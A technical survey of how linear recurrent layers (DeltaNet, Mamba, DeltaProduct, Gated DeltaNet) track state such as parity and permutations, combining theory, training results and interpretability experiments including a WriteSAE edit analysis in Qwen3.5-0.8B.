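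Diagonal layers with positive decays fail even without rounding. Berndt, Farjallah and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Time Series Generation with Neural Controlled Differential Equations*, use a task whose output is 1 only if the current input is 1 and the previous output was 0. For an input of all 1s, the correct output alternates between 1 and 0, starting with 1. They prove that a single diagonal layer with d channels and a linear readout cannot keep its error below ½ once the sequence has d + 2 tokens. A dense layer with two channels can approximate the output as closely as desired at any length.

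To remedy this, Grazzi and colleagues replace β with 2β in DeltaNet and each decay s in Mamba with 2s − 1, so that eigenvalues can range from −1 to 1. No transition can lengthen a vector, so the recurrence remains stable.

A diagonal layer with negative decays still has only one path per channel, so parity alone does not make the path sum harder. But GLA and Mamba-2 compute products of decays by adding logarithms, and a negative decay has no real logarithm. Early tests of negative decays in GLA gave worse results. One could add the logarithms of the absolute values and handle the signs separately. An analyst could divide the forgetting among tokens in the same way and separately record which tokens flipped the sign.

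### Counting to three

Allowing negative eigenvalues does not make every counting problem solvable. Suppose a model reads a string of 1s and has to output their count modulo 3. If the model has a single layer and its eigenvalues are real, its state eventually alternates between at most two values, but the task requires three.

Grazzi and colleagues prove that a model can count modulo m, where m is not a power of two, only if a product of 2^(i−1) transitions in some layer i has an eigenvalue that is not real. In the first layer, this product is a single transition. Because DeltaNet's transitions are symmetric, their eigenvalues are real, and one DeltaNet layer therefore cannot count modulo 3 at any β. Real diagonal transitions fail this condition at every depth, because their products are also real and diagonal.

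In a construction by Grazzi and colleagues, two DeltaNet layers add numbers modulo any m, provided β can reach 2. The first layer can mark odd and even positions by flipping a sign at every token. The second layer uses a different reflection at odd positions than at even ones. Two different reflections in a row make a rotation, which can have complex eigenvalues.

They also prove that if each transition may be a product of several Householder matrices, one layer with k − 1 reflections per token can track any system in which every change can be undone and moves at most k items. Swaps move two items, so one reflection is enough. A permutation of five items can need four.

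Their most general theorem covers every regular language, meaning every pattern that a finite-state machine can recognize. The proof splits the machine into a chain of simpler ones, in which each input either permutes the states or resets them all to the same state. Each layer simulates one machine in the chain. Permutations are products of reflections, and a reset requires a zero transition matrix. Building that matrix from Householder factors takes one factor per dimension, but a single decay of zero also produces it. This is an argument for combining Householder factors with decay, as Gated DeltaNet does.

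The theorem has little bearing on models of realistic size, because the construction for a machine with n states may need up to 2^n layers and up to n Householder factors per token. Grazzi and colleagues also left open whether several ordinary DeltaNet layers, with one factor per token, can compose arbitrary permutations of three or more items.

### Swaps and circuit depth

Parity is an obstacle only for layers without sign changes. Merrill and colleagues found an obstacle for diagonal layers that does not depend on sign. They compare these layers with circuits:

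- TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve, with gates that can test whether at least a given number of their inputs are 1.
- NC¹ contains the problems that circuits of ordinary two-input gates can solve when the depth grows with the logarithm of the input length.

The theorem assumes a fixed number of layers and numbers whose digit count grows only logarithmically with sequence length. Under these assumptions, TC⁰ circuits can simulate any model with diagonal transitions, including Mamba. This is possible because the weight of an earlier token in a diagonal layer involves only products of scalars, one product per channel, and these fixed-depth circuits can multiply a long list of numbers and add up the results. The theorem also covers transitions that become diagonal in one shared basis.

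David Barrington proved in 1989 that the word problem for S_5 is among the hardest problems in NC¹. If TC⁰ and NC¹ are different, no diagonal model of this kind can solve it at arbitrary length. A single layer can solve it if its transition can be any matrix computed from the current token. Merrill and colleagues prove that such a layer can recognize every regular language, because it can store the rule for each input as a matrix.

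The first result depends on the conjecture that TC⁰ ≠ NC¹. AI systems settled several other questions in complexity theory in 2026, but this one still appears to be open, and *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists it as unproved. In October, OpenAI proved L = RL = BPL, which implies that randomness does not extend what a computation with logarithmic memory can decide (Computational Complexity, *Complexity and Lean*, 2026). Both TC⁰ and NC¹ lie inside L, and the proof does not separate them. In November, Anthropic proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP (Computational Complexity, *VP ≠ VNP*, 2026), but this does not separate TC⁰ from NC¹ either.

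The parity theorem does not depend on the conjecture. Parity is in TC⁰, so the circuit argument does not rule it out for diagonal models, and Mamba can solve it if its decays are allowed to be negative.

### Totals and ordered words

In *Theoretical Foundations of Deep Selective State-Space Models*, Muca Cirone, Orvieto and colleagues (2024) explain the role of order in a way that closely matches path expansion. They study continuous-time versions of these layers, whose input is a curve with several channels. The state is a sum over words, which are ordered sequences of channels. Each word contributes the product of its channels' matrices, multiplied by a number that depends only on the input curve. Together these numbers form the curve's signature.

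The same grouping works for a delta-rule layer whose tokens use only a few different keys. Let a be the swap of positions 1 and 2, and b the swap of positions 2 and 3. Each path stops at some tokens, and the letters of those tokens spell a word. All paths with the same word have the same weight, so we only need to count how often each word occurs in the sequence, with gaps allowed.

| Sequence | Count of a | Count of b | Count of ab | Count of ba | Where the item in position 1 ends up |
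|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| abab | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | Position 2 |
| aabb | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 | Position 1 |

The two sequences have the same single-letter counts. Their counts of ab and ba differ, but in both rows they add up to 4, the count of a times the count of b. If the transitions commuted, ab and ba would have the same coefficient, so only this sum would affect the output. The same holds for longer words, so a layer with commuting transitions could not distinguish the two sequences.

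Muca Cirone and colleagues prove the general version. Dense transitions allow the weight of an earlier input to be any continuous function of everything that has happened since, while diagonal transitions allow it to depend only on the total change in each driving signal since then. In a real diagonal layer, these signals may already contain information about order, for example if an earlier layer computed them. Stacking diagonal layers recovers the full range of functions, but only as the number of layers goes to infinity.

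DeltaNet's transitions lie between diagonal and dense. *Structured Linear CDEs* (Walker, Yang and colleagues, 2025) includes them in its framework as diagonal-plus-low-rank matrices, and cites a proof that such matrices match dense ones if the rank grows with the layer's width. Each DeltaNet token changes the memory by a rank-one matrix, so the proof doesn't settle what a layer of fixed rank can do. The framework also assumes unlimited precision.

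### What trained models learn

Grazzi and colleagues tested the wider eigenvalue range on small models, with two layers for parity and three for modular arithmetic. For both tasks, they trained on sequences of 3 to 40 tokens and tested on lengths from 40 to 256. An arithmetic problem looks like 2 − 3 − 3 × 2, with the answer taken modulo 5. A score of 0 means random guessing and 1 means perfect accuracy.

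| Model | Eigenvalue range | Parity, best of three runs | Arithmetic, best of three runs | Arithmetic, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 0 to 1 | 0.000 | 0.095 | 0.066 |
| Mamba | −1 to 1 | 1.000 | 0.241 | 0.214 |
| DeltaNet | 0 to 1 | 0.017 | 0.314 | 0.214 |
| DeltaNet | −1 to 1 | 1.000 | 0.971 | 0.826 |
| Transformer | not applicable | 0.022 | 0.031 | 0.018 |

The parity results fit the theorem very well. On arithmetic, the wider range helps DeltaNet far more than Mamba, as expected if the task also requires mixing. DeltaNet's median is well below its best run, so training does not always find a good solution. When the expressions contain brackets, which no finite-state machine can handle in general, the wider range raises DeltaNet's best score only from 0.194 to 0.260.

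For S_5, Grazzi and colleagues trained models to output the running product after every token, and counted a sequence as correct only if every output was correct. Training sequences had 32 tokens, or 64 in the version with several tokens per permutation. Test sequences had up to 500. They varied which permutations could appear in the input:

| Input | Result |
|---|---|
| Only swaps and the identity | One DeltaNet layer with the wider range learned the task fully. Five layers with the original range got only slightly beyond the training length. |
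| Permutations that move up to three items | All models did much worse, but five DeltaNet layers with the wider range still generalized well to longer sequences. |
| All permutations, four tokens for each | Five DeltaNet layers with the wider range worked up to about 200 tokens, or 50 permutations. One of the three runs failed. |
| All permutations, one token for each | Every model's accuracy fell to zero before 30 tokens. |

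The first row is a fair test of tracking because swaps can generate all 120 permutations, and all of them occur as correct outputs. In the third row, each permutation comes with three blank tokens, which give the layer extra transitions for building that permutation. Mamba did poorly on all four versions of the task with either eigenvalue range.

A diagonal layer can still do well when order doesn't matter. On addition modulo 60, Mamba with the wider range did best, ahead of DeltaNet. Grazzi and colleagues ran this test with only one seed, and they suspect the models learned shortcuts, because none generalized very well to longer sequences.

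Merrill and colleagues compared three groups with 60 elements each, so that only the multiplication rule differed, and measured how many layers a model needs for more than 90% accuracy. The groups were addition modulo 60, A_4 × Z_5, and A_5, which contains the permutations of five items that an even number of swaps can produce. Order matters in both A_5 and A_4 × Z_5, but TC⁰ circuits can solve the word problem for A_4 × Z_5. A single layer with dense, input-dependent transitions was enough for all three groups. Mamba and transformers needed more layers as the sequences got longer for both groups in which order matters.

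The circuit theorem predicts this for A_5 but not for A_4 × Z_5. Mamba may be unable to express a solution for the second group, or training may fail to find one. Muca Cirone and colleagues repeated the A_5 test with sequences of 3 to 20 tokens. At 20 tokens, neither Mamba nor a transformer reached 90% accuracy with up to four blocks, while the dense recurrence reached it with one block.

The benefit for ordinary language is less clear. Grazzi and colleagues trained DeltaNet models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text. The wider range improved predictions on code and mathematics, but the average score on standard benchmarks fell from 53.1% to 52.4%. In Mamba, the wider range worsened predictions on code and mathematics.

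### What tracking does to the path sum

In the swap example, the correct answer can depend entirely on the longest path. An item starts in position 1, and we swap positions 1 and 2, then positions 2 and 3. The keys are (1, −1, 0)/√2 and (0, 1, −1)/√2, their overlap is −½, and β = 2. The table shows each path's contribution when we query each position.

| Path of the item | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
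|---|---|---|---|
| No stops | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Stop at the first swap | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Stop at the second swap | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stop at both swaps | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Sum | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Counting only the direct and one-hop paths would place the item in position 2. The two-hop path moves it to position 3. If the swaps come in the opposite order, the first swap does not touch the item, so the two-hop path has zero weight and the item ends up in position 2.

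Repeated changes make the cancellation much larger. In the earlier example with ten identical keys, the weights of the 1,024 paths sum to (1 − β)^10, and their absolute values sum to (1 + β)^10. The table compares β = 1 with β = 2.

| β | Sum of absolute weights | Actual total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 0 |
| 2 | 59,049 | 1 |

The cancellation also happens at β = 1, so it comes from the repeated keys rather than the reflections. Reflections make the weights of individual paths larger and keep the result from fading. At β = 2, the path that stops at all ten tokens has a weight of 1,024, and leaving it out would change the total from 1 to −1,023.

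For parity, we can avoid the problem by merging identical keys before expanding. An even number of identical reflections does nothing, and an odd number is equivalent to one. Alternating swaps do not merge this way, because their keys overlap only partly. Alternating the two swaps from the example for six steps returns every item to its original position. The first item then has weight 1 in position 1, while the absolute weights of its 64 paths sum to 25. With β = 1, the same six steps spread the item over the three positions with weights of about 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, so the memory retains almost no information about where the item started.

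The cost of listing paths and the ability to track state therefore do not rise together:

| Layer | Paths across n later tokens | Parity at any length | Swaps at any length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal, decays from 0 to 1 | One per channel | No | No |
| Diagonal, decays from −1 to 1 | One per channel | Yes | No, if TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ |
| DeltaNet, β up to 1 | 2^n | No | No |
| DeltaNet, β up to 2 | 2^n | Yes | Yes |

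The third row is the worst for an analyst because its layer has as many paths as the fourth row's but can't even solve parity. The layer still has other advantages over a diagonal one, such as being able to replace the value stored under a single key.

The setting in the last row also makes short lists of paths less reliable for ordinary text. With random keys, doubling β halves the number of later tokens such a list can cover, because nβ/d has to stay well below 1.

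### Which released models allow it

Olmo Hybrid, a 7-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI, allows negative eigenvalues. Three quarters of its layers are Gated DeltaNet layers with the transition α(I − 2βkkᵀ), and the rest use attention. According to the *Olmo Hybrid* paper, Qwen3-Next, Qwen3.5 and Kimi Linear do not allow them. Their recurrent layers therefore belong in the same group as DeltaNet with β up to 1.

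Even in Olmo Hybrid, α and β are strictly between 0 and 1, so a transition can approach an exact reflection but never reach it. With a factor of −0.98 per flip, for example, a stored value keeps about 13% of its size after 100 flips. Its sign is still correct, but other content in the memory can obscure it more easily.

RWKV-7 can also produce a negative eigenvalue, because it decays the memory but not the content it subtracts. If every decay is 0.8 and every erase strength is close to 1, the factor along the removal key is about −0.2. The sign changes, but about 80% of the content is lost each time.

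The Olmo Hybrid team chose the extension because of its theoretical benefits. They defined a task called state-based recall, in which the input contains a long string of bits, five pointers into it and a list of swaps among the pointers. After the swaps, the model must output the bit that the first pointer refers to. A recurrent layer can track the swaps but cannot store an arbitrarily long string in a fixed-size memory. Attention can look up the bit but, assuming TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, cannot track the swaps. The team proved that a model with both kinds of layer can solve the task. In experiments on small models, the hybrid remained accurate as the inputs grew, while the purely recurrent model and the transformer got worse.

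The full-size model, Olmo Hybrid, matched the accuracy of Olmo 3, a comparable transformer, on the knowledge benchmark MMLU after 49% fewer training tokens. But Olmo Hybrid replaces attention layers with recurrent ones, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of negative eigenvalues. The results on code, where state tracking should be useful, are mixed. Olmo Hybrid scored lower than Olmo 3 after the main training phase (17.1 against 19.6) and slightly higher after further training on selected data (32.9 against 32.1).

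## DeltaProduct on permutations of four items: reading the state as rotations

One reflection per token is enough to track swaps, but a single token can also stand for a permutation that moves three or four items. DeltaProduct handles such tokens by taking several delta steps per token. This produces even more paths than DeltaNet has, but we can explain what a trained DeltaProduct layer does with permutations of four items well without listing paths. The layer appears to track the items by representing their permutations as rotations of a cube.

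### Several delta steps per token

For each token t, the layer computes n_h keys, values and write strengths, and applies the delta update n_h times in a row. The transition is therefore a product of n_h generalized Householder matrices:

A_t = (I − β_{t,1}k_{t,1}k_{t,1}ᵀ) ⋯ (I − β_{t,n_h}k_{t,n_h}k_{t,n_h}ᵀ)

With n_h = 1, DeltaProduct is DeltaNet. For larger n_h, *DeltaProduct* reuses DeltaNet's code by running it on a sequence n_h times as long and keeping only every n_h-th output. The triangular system from the earlier section still gives the exact weights for this longer sequence.

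A path can stop at any subset of the intervening tokens' keys, in order, so n intervening tokens with n_h steps each give 2^(n_h·n) paths. For ten tokens, that is 1,024 paths with one step per token, about a million with two, and about a trillion with four.

Extra steps are most useful when a token's keys partly overlap. If the keys are identical, the steps merge into a single step. If the keys are orthogonal, the steps multiply to a symmetric matrix, whose eigenvalues are real, so the only rotation it can produce in a plane is a half-turn.

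### Two reflections make a rotation

A reflection reverses the part of a vector that lies along the key, so in two dimensions its mirror is the line at right angles to the key. Suppose an arrow points 20° anticlockwise from the horizontal axis. The first key lies along that axis, so its mirror is vertical and sends the arrow to 160°. The second key points at 45°, so its mirror is at 135°. The arrow is 25° past this mirror and lands 25° on the other side, at 110°. Together, the two reflections have turned the arrow by 90°, twice the angle between the keys, and they would turn an arrow at any other starting angle by the same amount.

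The matrices give the same result. With keys (1, 0) and (cos θ, sin θ) and both write strengths at 2, the two reflections are, row by row,

(−1, 0), (0, 1) and (−cos 2θ, −sin 2θ), (−sin 2θ, cos 2θ)

and their product is

(cos 2θ, sin 2θ), (−sin 2θ, cos 2θ)

which rotates every row of the memory by 2θ. For θ = 45° it turns (x, y) into (−y, x). Applying the reflections in the opposite order turns the row the other way, into (y, −x).

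The write strengths don't have to be exactly 2. A rotation other than a half-turn needs complex eigenvalues, and *DeltaProduct* proves that two steps can have them only if both write strengths exceed 1. If both are β = 1.5, the keys must also be more than about 19.5° apart but not orthogonal. The eigenvalues then have size 0.5, so repeated turns quickly shrink the state. Only write strengths close to 2 can preserve it over a long sequence.

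As with the swaps in the previous section, the paths' contributions partly cancel, and no single path shows that the state has made a quarter turn.

### Four items as the diagonals of a cube

A cube has four space diagonals, which connect opposite corners. The 24 rotations that map the cube onto itself each permute these diagonals in a different way, giving all 24 permutations of four items. A layer can therefore track four items by keeping the cube's current orientation in its memory.

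This takes fewer reflections than the swap construction from the previous section, in which each item has its own coordinate. Moving four items in a cycle takes three swaps there, so three reflections. On the cube, the same permutation is a quarter turn about an axis through two opposite faces. Any rotation in three dimensions is a product of two reflections, and the keys (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0)/√2 produce this quarter turn.

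The angle between a token's two keys must be half the angle of the rotation. We can therefore work out what the keys of an exact tracker should look like:

| Permutation | Number of such permutations | Rotation of the cube | Angle between the two keys | Size of their overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 | none | 0° | 1 |
| Cycle of four items | 6 | 90° | 45° | 0.71 |
| Cycle of three items | 8 | 120° | 60° | 0.5 |
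| One swap | 6 | 180°, about an axis through two edges | 90° | 0 |
| Two separate swaps | 3 | 180°, about an axis through two faces | 90° | 0 |

Across 128 later tokens, such a layer has 2^256 paths (about 10^77), but the product of the 128 transitions is always one of 24 rotation matrices. That rotation fully describes how the tokens have changed the stored content.

The same idea works for A_5, the even permutations of five items, and two reflections per token are again enough. Five cubes fit symmetrically inside a regular dodecahedron, and the dodecahedron's 60 rotations produce every even permutation of the cubes.

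S_5 has no such shortcut. Howe (2026), in *The Automaton Underneath*, checked the matrix representations of S_5 in which each permutation has a different matrix and the matrices multiply as the permutations do. A cycle of five items takes four reflections in every one.

### How many reflections trained models needed

DeltaProduct trained one-layer models on two million sequences of 128 permutations each and tested them on sequences of up to 512. It also trained DeltaNet models of increasing depth. All the models allowed write strengths up to 2.

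| Group | Reflections per token in the swap construction | Reflections one layer needed in training | Layers DeltaNet needed to fit 128 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| S_3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| S_4 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| A_5 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| S_5 | 4 | 4 | failed even with 10 |

The results for S_4 and A_5 match what we would expect from the rotations of the cube and the dodecahedron. An early version of *DeltaProduct* reported that DeltaNet could not learn S_4 with up to five layers, and the final version found that it needed six. On sequences longer than those in training, adding layers also worked less well than adding reflections. When write strengths were limited to at most 1, no number of steps per token was enough to learn even sequences of the training length.

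Enough reflections did not guarantee reliable tracking in other experiments. *M²RNN* (2026) tested a gated version of DeltaProduct with two reflections on S_3. The model was nearly perfect up to 256 tokens but failed on longer sequences, while a GRU, an older nonlinear recurrent network, stayed above 99% up to 512.

*Symmetry in Time* (Shikder, Dey and colleagues, 2026) reports results for one-layer Gated DeltaProduct models trained on sequences of 3 to 40 tokens. On S_5 sequences of 40 to 256 tokens, accuracy was 88.7% when the input contained four different permutations, 57.4% with eight, and 1.2% with 32, which is close to the 0.8% expected from guessing.

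### Inside the trained S_4 layer

The DeltaProduct team then checked whether any head in the trained two-reflection model tracks the permutations by rotating a cube. The model's single layer has 12 heads with 32-dimensional keys. A head that rotates a cube should have both write strengths close to 2 and keys that lie in a three-dimensional subspace.

They recorded the write strengths for all 24 permutations. Only one of the 12 heads used both steps as reflections, with both write strengths close to 2 for every permutation. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most, to this head's keys. The first three components accounted for more than 95% of the variance.

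The three-dimensional keys are weaker evidence for the rotation reading than they may seem, because the swap construction's keys also span only three dimensions. Each of those keys is the difference between two of four coordinates. Geometrically, the swap construction tracks the symmetries of a tetrahedron, including reflections, instead of the rotations of a cube.

The write strengths distinguish the two. In the tetrahedron version, a single swap is one reflection, which produces a mirror image, whereas two reflections always combine into a rotation. A head that uses two full reflections for all 24 permutations, including single swaps, can therefore only be rotating. If it also tracks S_4 exactly in three dimensions, it must be using the rotations of a cube, because they are the only faithful representation of S_4 by three-dimensional rotations, up to the choice of axes.

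However, the analysis does not establish that the head's tracking is exact. The team did not compare the angles between the head's keys with those of the cube, which would be a much more demanding test. The remaining 5% of the variance could also matter over hundreds of tokens. The evidence is correlational, since the team did not change the head's write strengths or keys to see whether the answers changed accordingly. They also knew in advance which group to look for.

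### Intervening on a tracking head

A later study supplies part of the missing causal test, on a larger model and a different task. Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, trained a 280-million-parameter DeltaNet to predict the next token in Python sessions whose commands permute five variables and occasionally print some of their values. With write strengths up to 2, DeltaNet learned the task and remained accurate on longer sessions, while a transformer of the same size did not learn it.

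This is compatible with DeltaNet's failure on S_5 with ten layers. A Python command that permutes five variables takes several tokens, so DeltaNet can apply several reflections for each permutation. The extra transitions probably help, as they did when Grazzi and colleagues spread each permutation over four tokens.

In layer 12, one head set most of its write strengths close to 2, and its keys occupied far fewer dimensions than those of any other head in the network. Siems and colleagues gradually scaled down each head's write strengths in this layer until none could exceed 1. Only the change to the head with write strengths near 2 made the model's predictions about the variables less accurate.

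So the head is necessary for tracking in this model, while no other single head in layer 12 is. The experiment does not rule out a contribution from other layers, where many write strengths also exceed 1. It also does not show which rotations or reflections the head uses, because any tracker that relies on reflections would fail under this intervention.

### Writes can hide a working tracker

Howe's experiments show why it may be hard to tell from a model's answers that its transitions are correct. Howe trained small recurrent layers to track the position of one item. In these layers, each token multiplies a state vector by a product of reflections and then adds a learned vector. Models with enough reflections had perfect accuracy at the training length of 32 tokens, but their median accuracy on S_5 was 20% at 512 tokens. When Howe removed the added vector and trained the same architecture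 again, the median rose to 100%.

The failing models had often learned the right transitions. Howe set only the added vectors to zero in trained models. With the smallest sufficient number of reflections, this restored accurate tracking at 512 tokens in 18 of 20 runs across parity, S_4, A_5 and S_5.

This intervention removes every path that starts at a later write and keeps those that start from the initial state. The remaining paths sum to the initial state multiplied by one ordered product of reflections, which gives the correct answer.

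Howe also started training from hand-built exact solutions with the added vectors at zero. Training made these vectors grow, and accuracy on S_5 at 512 tokens fell to 23%. The vectors may have grown because the training objective rewards larger outputs and reflections can't lengthen the state. In a language model, the writes carry the content the layer has to remember, so deleting them is useful only as a diagnostic.

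Howe's S_4 models needed three reflections per token; with two, their accuracy was 27% even at the training length. Howe attributes the difference from the DeltaProduct models to the form of the task. On the cube, swapping two items is a half-turn that exchanges their diagonals and reverses the other two. Reversing a diagonal leaves the line unchanged but changes the sign of the vector along it. Howe's task required a linear readout of an item's position from the state, and a linear function cannot ignore that sign. The DeltaProduct models had a more flexible readout and were trained to identify the whole permutation. An analyst therefore can't infer the geometry from the group alone.

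### Cost and language modelling

The recurrence's running time grows roughly in proportion to n_h. On sequences of 8,192 tokens, the early version of *DeltaProduct* measured about 6 milliseconds per layer with one step per token, 11 with two, 15 with three and 20 with four.

DeltaProduct's gains on ordinary language are modest. The table shows average scores on standard benchmarks for models with the same number of parameters. DeltaNet has wider heads to make up for DeltaProduct's additional projections.

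| Parameters | DeltaNet | Two steps per token | Three steps per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 213 million | 40.23 | 40.88 | 41.01 |
| 392 million | 43.70 | 45.08 | 44.10 |
| 805 million | 48.55 | 49.00 | 49.95 |

The difference is clearer on texts longer than the 4,096 tokens used in training. DeltaNet's predictions get worse there, while those of the three-step model barely change. The DeltaProduct paper hypothesizes that its model forgets faster. Clearing a memory with 128 key dimensions takes at least 128 erasures, which is 128 tokens for DeltaNet but 43 with three steps per token. If this is right, the gains come from erasing with write strengths near 1, and a head that helps with text may not contain any rotations.

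### Are more expressive layers harder to analyse?

More expressive transitions make paths harder to list, but weaker ones can move the difficulty to other parts of the model. *DeltaProduct* includes a construction that tracks permutations of any number of items with one reflection per token and four layers. One of its feed-forward networks must act as a lookup table over recent tokens, which for four items has 6 × 24^6 entries, more than a billion. With two reflections per token, one layer can track the same permutations as rotations of a cube. The trained six-layer DeltaNet presumably learned a solution smaller than the table, but that solution is spread over several layers with nonlinear steps between them, and the paper analyses only the one-layer model.

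There is also a theoretical reason to expect readable structure in a tracker. Shikder and colleagues prove that a recurrence can track a group at every sequence length only if its transitions generate that group, or a larger one that reduces to it when the readout discards certain differences. The proof assumes a continuous readout and a state that neither decays nor receives writes.

This structure lets us check a model for all sequence lengths at once. If the transitions generate finitely many states, we only need to check the readout on every reachable pair of state and correct answer. For an exact cube tracker, there are at most 24 × 24 = 576 pairs. If each transition has an error of at most ε and the readout tolerates errors smaller than r, the answers are correct for sequences shorter than r/ε, which is 200 tokens when r = 0.2 and ε = 0.001.

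Shikder and colleagues also read the transitions of trained models directly. They built a layer whose state is a quaternion, four numbers that can represent a rotation in three dimensions, and trained it on sequences of slightly faulty quantum gates. The learned transitions matched the true rotation angles to three decimal places, including 176.400° for a faulty gate whose intended rotation was 180°. They designed this layer to make rotations easy to read, and they leave open whether transitions could be read this way in large models that also contain attention.

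Another result suggests that unused expressivity makes analysis harder. When Howe gave the parity models two or four reflections per token, although one is enough, setting the added vectors to zero restored accurate tracking in only one or two of five runs. The extra reflections had apparently adapted to the added vectors, so their effects were no longer easy to separate. The task and training procedure were the same, but the result shows only how well one particular repair works.

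Much of what a language model has to track does not form a group. A group requires every change to be reversible, and in these experiments the input also specifies exactly which change took place. Real programs overwrite variables and branch on values that do not appear in the text. Siems and colleagues point out that when values are hidden, a model has to maintain probabilities over several possible states and rescale them after each observation. A linear recurrence cannot rescale them inside its state. In one of their examples, the unscaled probabilities halve with every observation until they vanish in finite precision. A layer trained on such data may still use reflections, but there is no known set of rotations to compare them with.

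Trained nonlinear networks also show group structure. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) reports that recurrent networks learned the basic components of a group's representation one at a time, for a group in which order does not matter. But no study seems to have measured the trade-off itself. That would require training layers with different transitions to the same accuracy on the same task, then comparing how well a short description of each layer predicts the effects of interventions.

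## One memory write in Qwen3.5-0.8B: predicting its effect without the erase terms

Heads that track permutations depend on paths with many hops. Most heads in a language model probably do something simpler, so it may be possible to ignore the hops there. Experiments from May 2026 come close to testing this. They use WriteSAE, a method that finds recurring patterns in a recurrent layer's memory, and test a formula that predicts how editing one pattern changes the model's output. The formula has no erase terms, yet it fits very well at one head of Qwen3.5-0.8B. However, the fit includes a free scaling factor that can compensate for the missing paths, so it doesn't show that those paths are small.

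### A dictionary of writes

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a dictionary of vectors and rebuilds a model's activations as weighted sums of a few of them. The dictionary has far more vectors than the activations have dimensions (*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026), and ideally each vector stands for a recognizable feature of the text.

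For each token, a Gated DeltaNet layer adds the matrix β_t v_t k_tᵀ to its memory. This matrix has rank one because it is an outer product of two vectors. WriteSAE's dictionary entries (atoms) are also rank-one matrices, so one atom can replace one write, which a vector can't do. For the 128-by-128 memory of a Qwen3.5 head, an atom takes 256 numbers to specify, while an arbitrary matrix of that size takes 16,384.

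Each head has its own dictionary of 2,048 atoms, trained on memory states from about five million token positions. Only 316 atoms are ever active at head 4 of layer 9, the head that the experiments study most closely. Fewer than 1% of individual atoms have a close match in a second training run with a different random seed, though results for the dictionary as a whole are more stable.

### How an edit travels through the memory

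Suppose we add a small matrix ε x yᵀ to the memory after token s. Here x is a direction among the values, y is a direction among the keys, and ε sets the size of the edit. We then run the rest of the text with and without the edit. Both runs add the same writes, so the writes cancel when we subtract one memory from the other. *Recurrent Amplification and Exact Nonexpansiveness Criteria for Query-Driven Erasure* (2026) gives this derivation for a more general layer. What remains is the edit multiplied by every later transition:

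ΔS_t = ε x (yᵀ A_{s+1} A_{s+2} ⋯ A_t)

and the head's output changes by

Δo_t = ε x (yᵀ A_{s+1} A_{s+2} ⋯ A_t q_t)

This is exact for a single edited layer and a fixed text. The edit changes the layer's output, which only later layers read, so the layer's own keys, gates and values stay the same at every later token. Many of these layers store a short history for their convolution, as *Beyond K/V Caches* (2026) explains for Qwen3.5, but editing the memory matrix doesn't change it. If the model is generating text, the edit can change which words come next, which changes the later keys.

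The bracket is the same sum over paths as before, with y in place of a source token's key. In Gated DeltaNet, the forget gates α move to the front and the rest expands into

yᵀq_t − Σ_j β_j (yᵀk_j)(k_jᵀq_t) + …

where j runs over the later tokens and the dots stand for paths with two or more hops. The WriteSAE formula keeps only the first term, the path with no hops. For the change in one output token's logit it gives

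Δlogit ≈ ε · G · (yᵀq_t) · (effect of x on that logit)

where G is, to begin with, the product of the forget gates. The justification for dropping the other terms is that y has little overlap with most later keys.

An example with one later token shows when this works. Let y = (1, 0), q = (0.8, 0.6), α = 0.9 and β = 1. The formula then gives a weight of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, whatever the later key is.

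| Later key | Overlap with y | Gates alone | Full transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| (0.1, 0.995) | 0.1 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 0.72 | 0.20 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.72 | 0 |

An overlap of 0.1 causes an error of about 8% here, which an analyst could often accept. In the last row, the later token uses the same key and overwrites the edit completely, but the formula predicts that most of the edit survives. So the formula is least reliable when the model updates the same item that the edit changed.

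Small overlaps also add up over distance. In the earlier estimate for random keys, n later tokens multiply the expected weight by (1 − β/d)^n when the query equals y. Random keys in 128 dimensions have a typical overlap of only 0.09. With β = 0.5, the erase terms leave 96% of the weight after ten tokens, 68% after 100 and 2% after 1,000, ignoring decay. In 16 dimensions, they leave 73% after ten tokens and 4% after 100. Near-orthogonality therefore justifies the formula only up to some distance.

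### Which vector meets the later keys

The published derivation mixes two conventions. Its recurrence puts the transition to the left of the memory, which is correct if the memory has keys as rows and values as columns. In that form, the later keys multiply the first vector of an atom. But the derivation measures the erase terms by the overlap of the second vector with the keys, and it reads the memory as S_t q_t. Both steps belong to the form we use here, with values as rows. Keys and values both have 128 entries in this model, so multiplying the wrong pair of vectors would not cause a shape error.

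A consistent version of the first form exists in Yao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *STEPQuant*, where the output is S_tᵀq_t instead.

The formula makes sense if the second vector is on the key side, as y is above. In 10,000 trials, the sign of the logit change always matched the sign of the second vector's overlap with the query. This supports the key-side reading, because a value-side vector would not be expected to predict that sign. Most likely, the recurrence is printed in the wrong form and the formula is correct. If the recurrence were right and the formula wrong, the argument about small overlaps would concern the wrong vector.

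### What the experiments measured

The first test replaces the model's own write with the scaled atom at a position where that atom is active, lets the model continue, and compares its output probabilities with those of the unedited model. At 92.4% of 4,851 positions in layers 1, 9 and 17 of Qwen3.5-0.8B, inserting the atom matched the unedited model's probabilities more closely than deleting the write did. The failures were concentrated at positions where deleting the write had little effect.

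This is good evidence that atoms resemble real writes, but it isn't evidence about the erase terms. After the replacement, the layer still runs with all of its transitions, so it keeps every path.

The second test checks the formula, which had a median R² of 0.98 at head 4 of layer 9 (1 is a perfect prediction, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average). A wider check used 50 atoms and four edit sizes, with 500 prompts for each of the 200 combinations, and every combination had an R² above 0.95. The fit was this good only for the output tokens that the edit affected most, and R² had dropped to about 0.05 by the fiftieth token.

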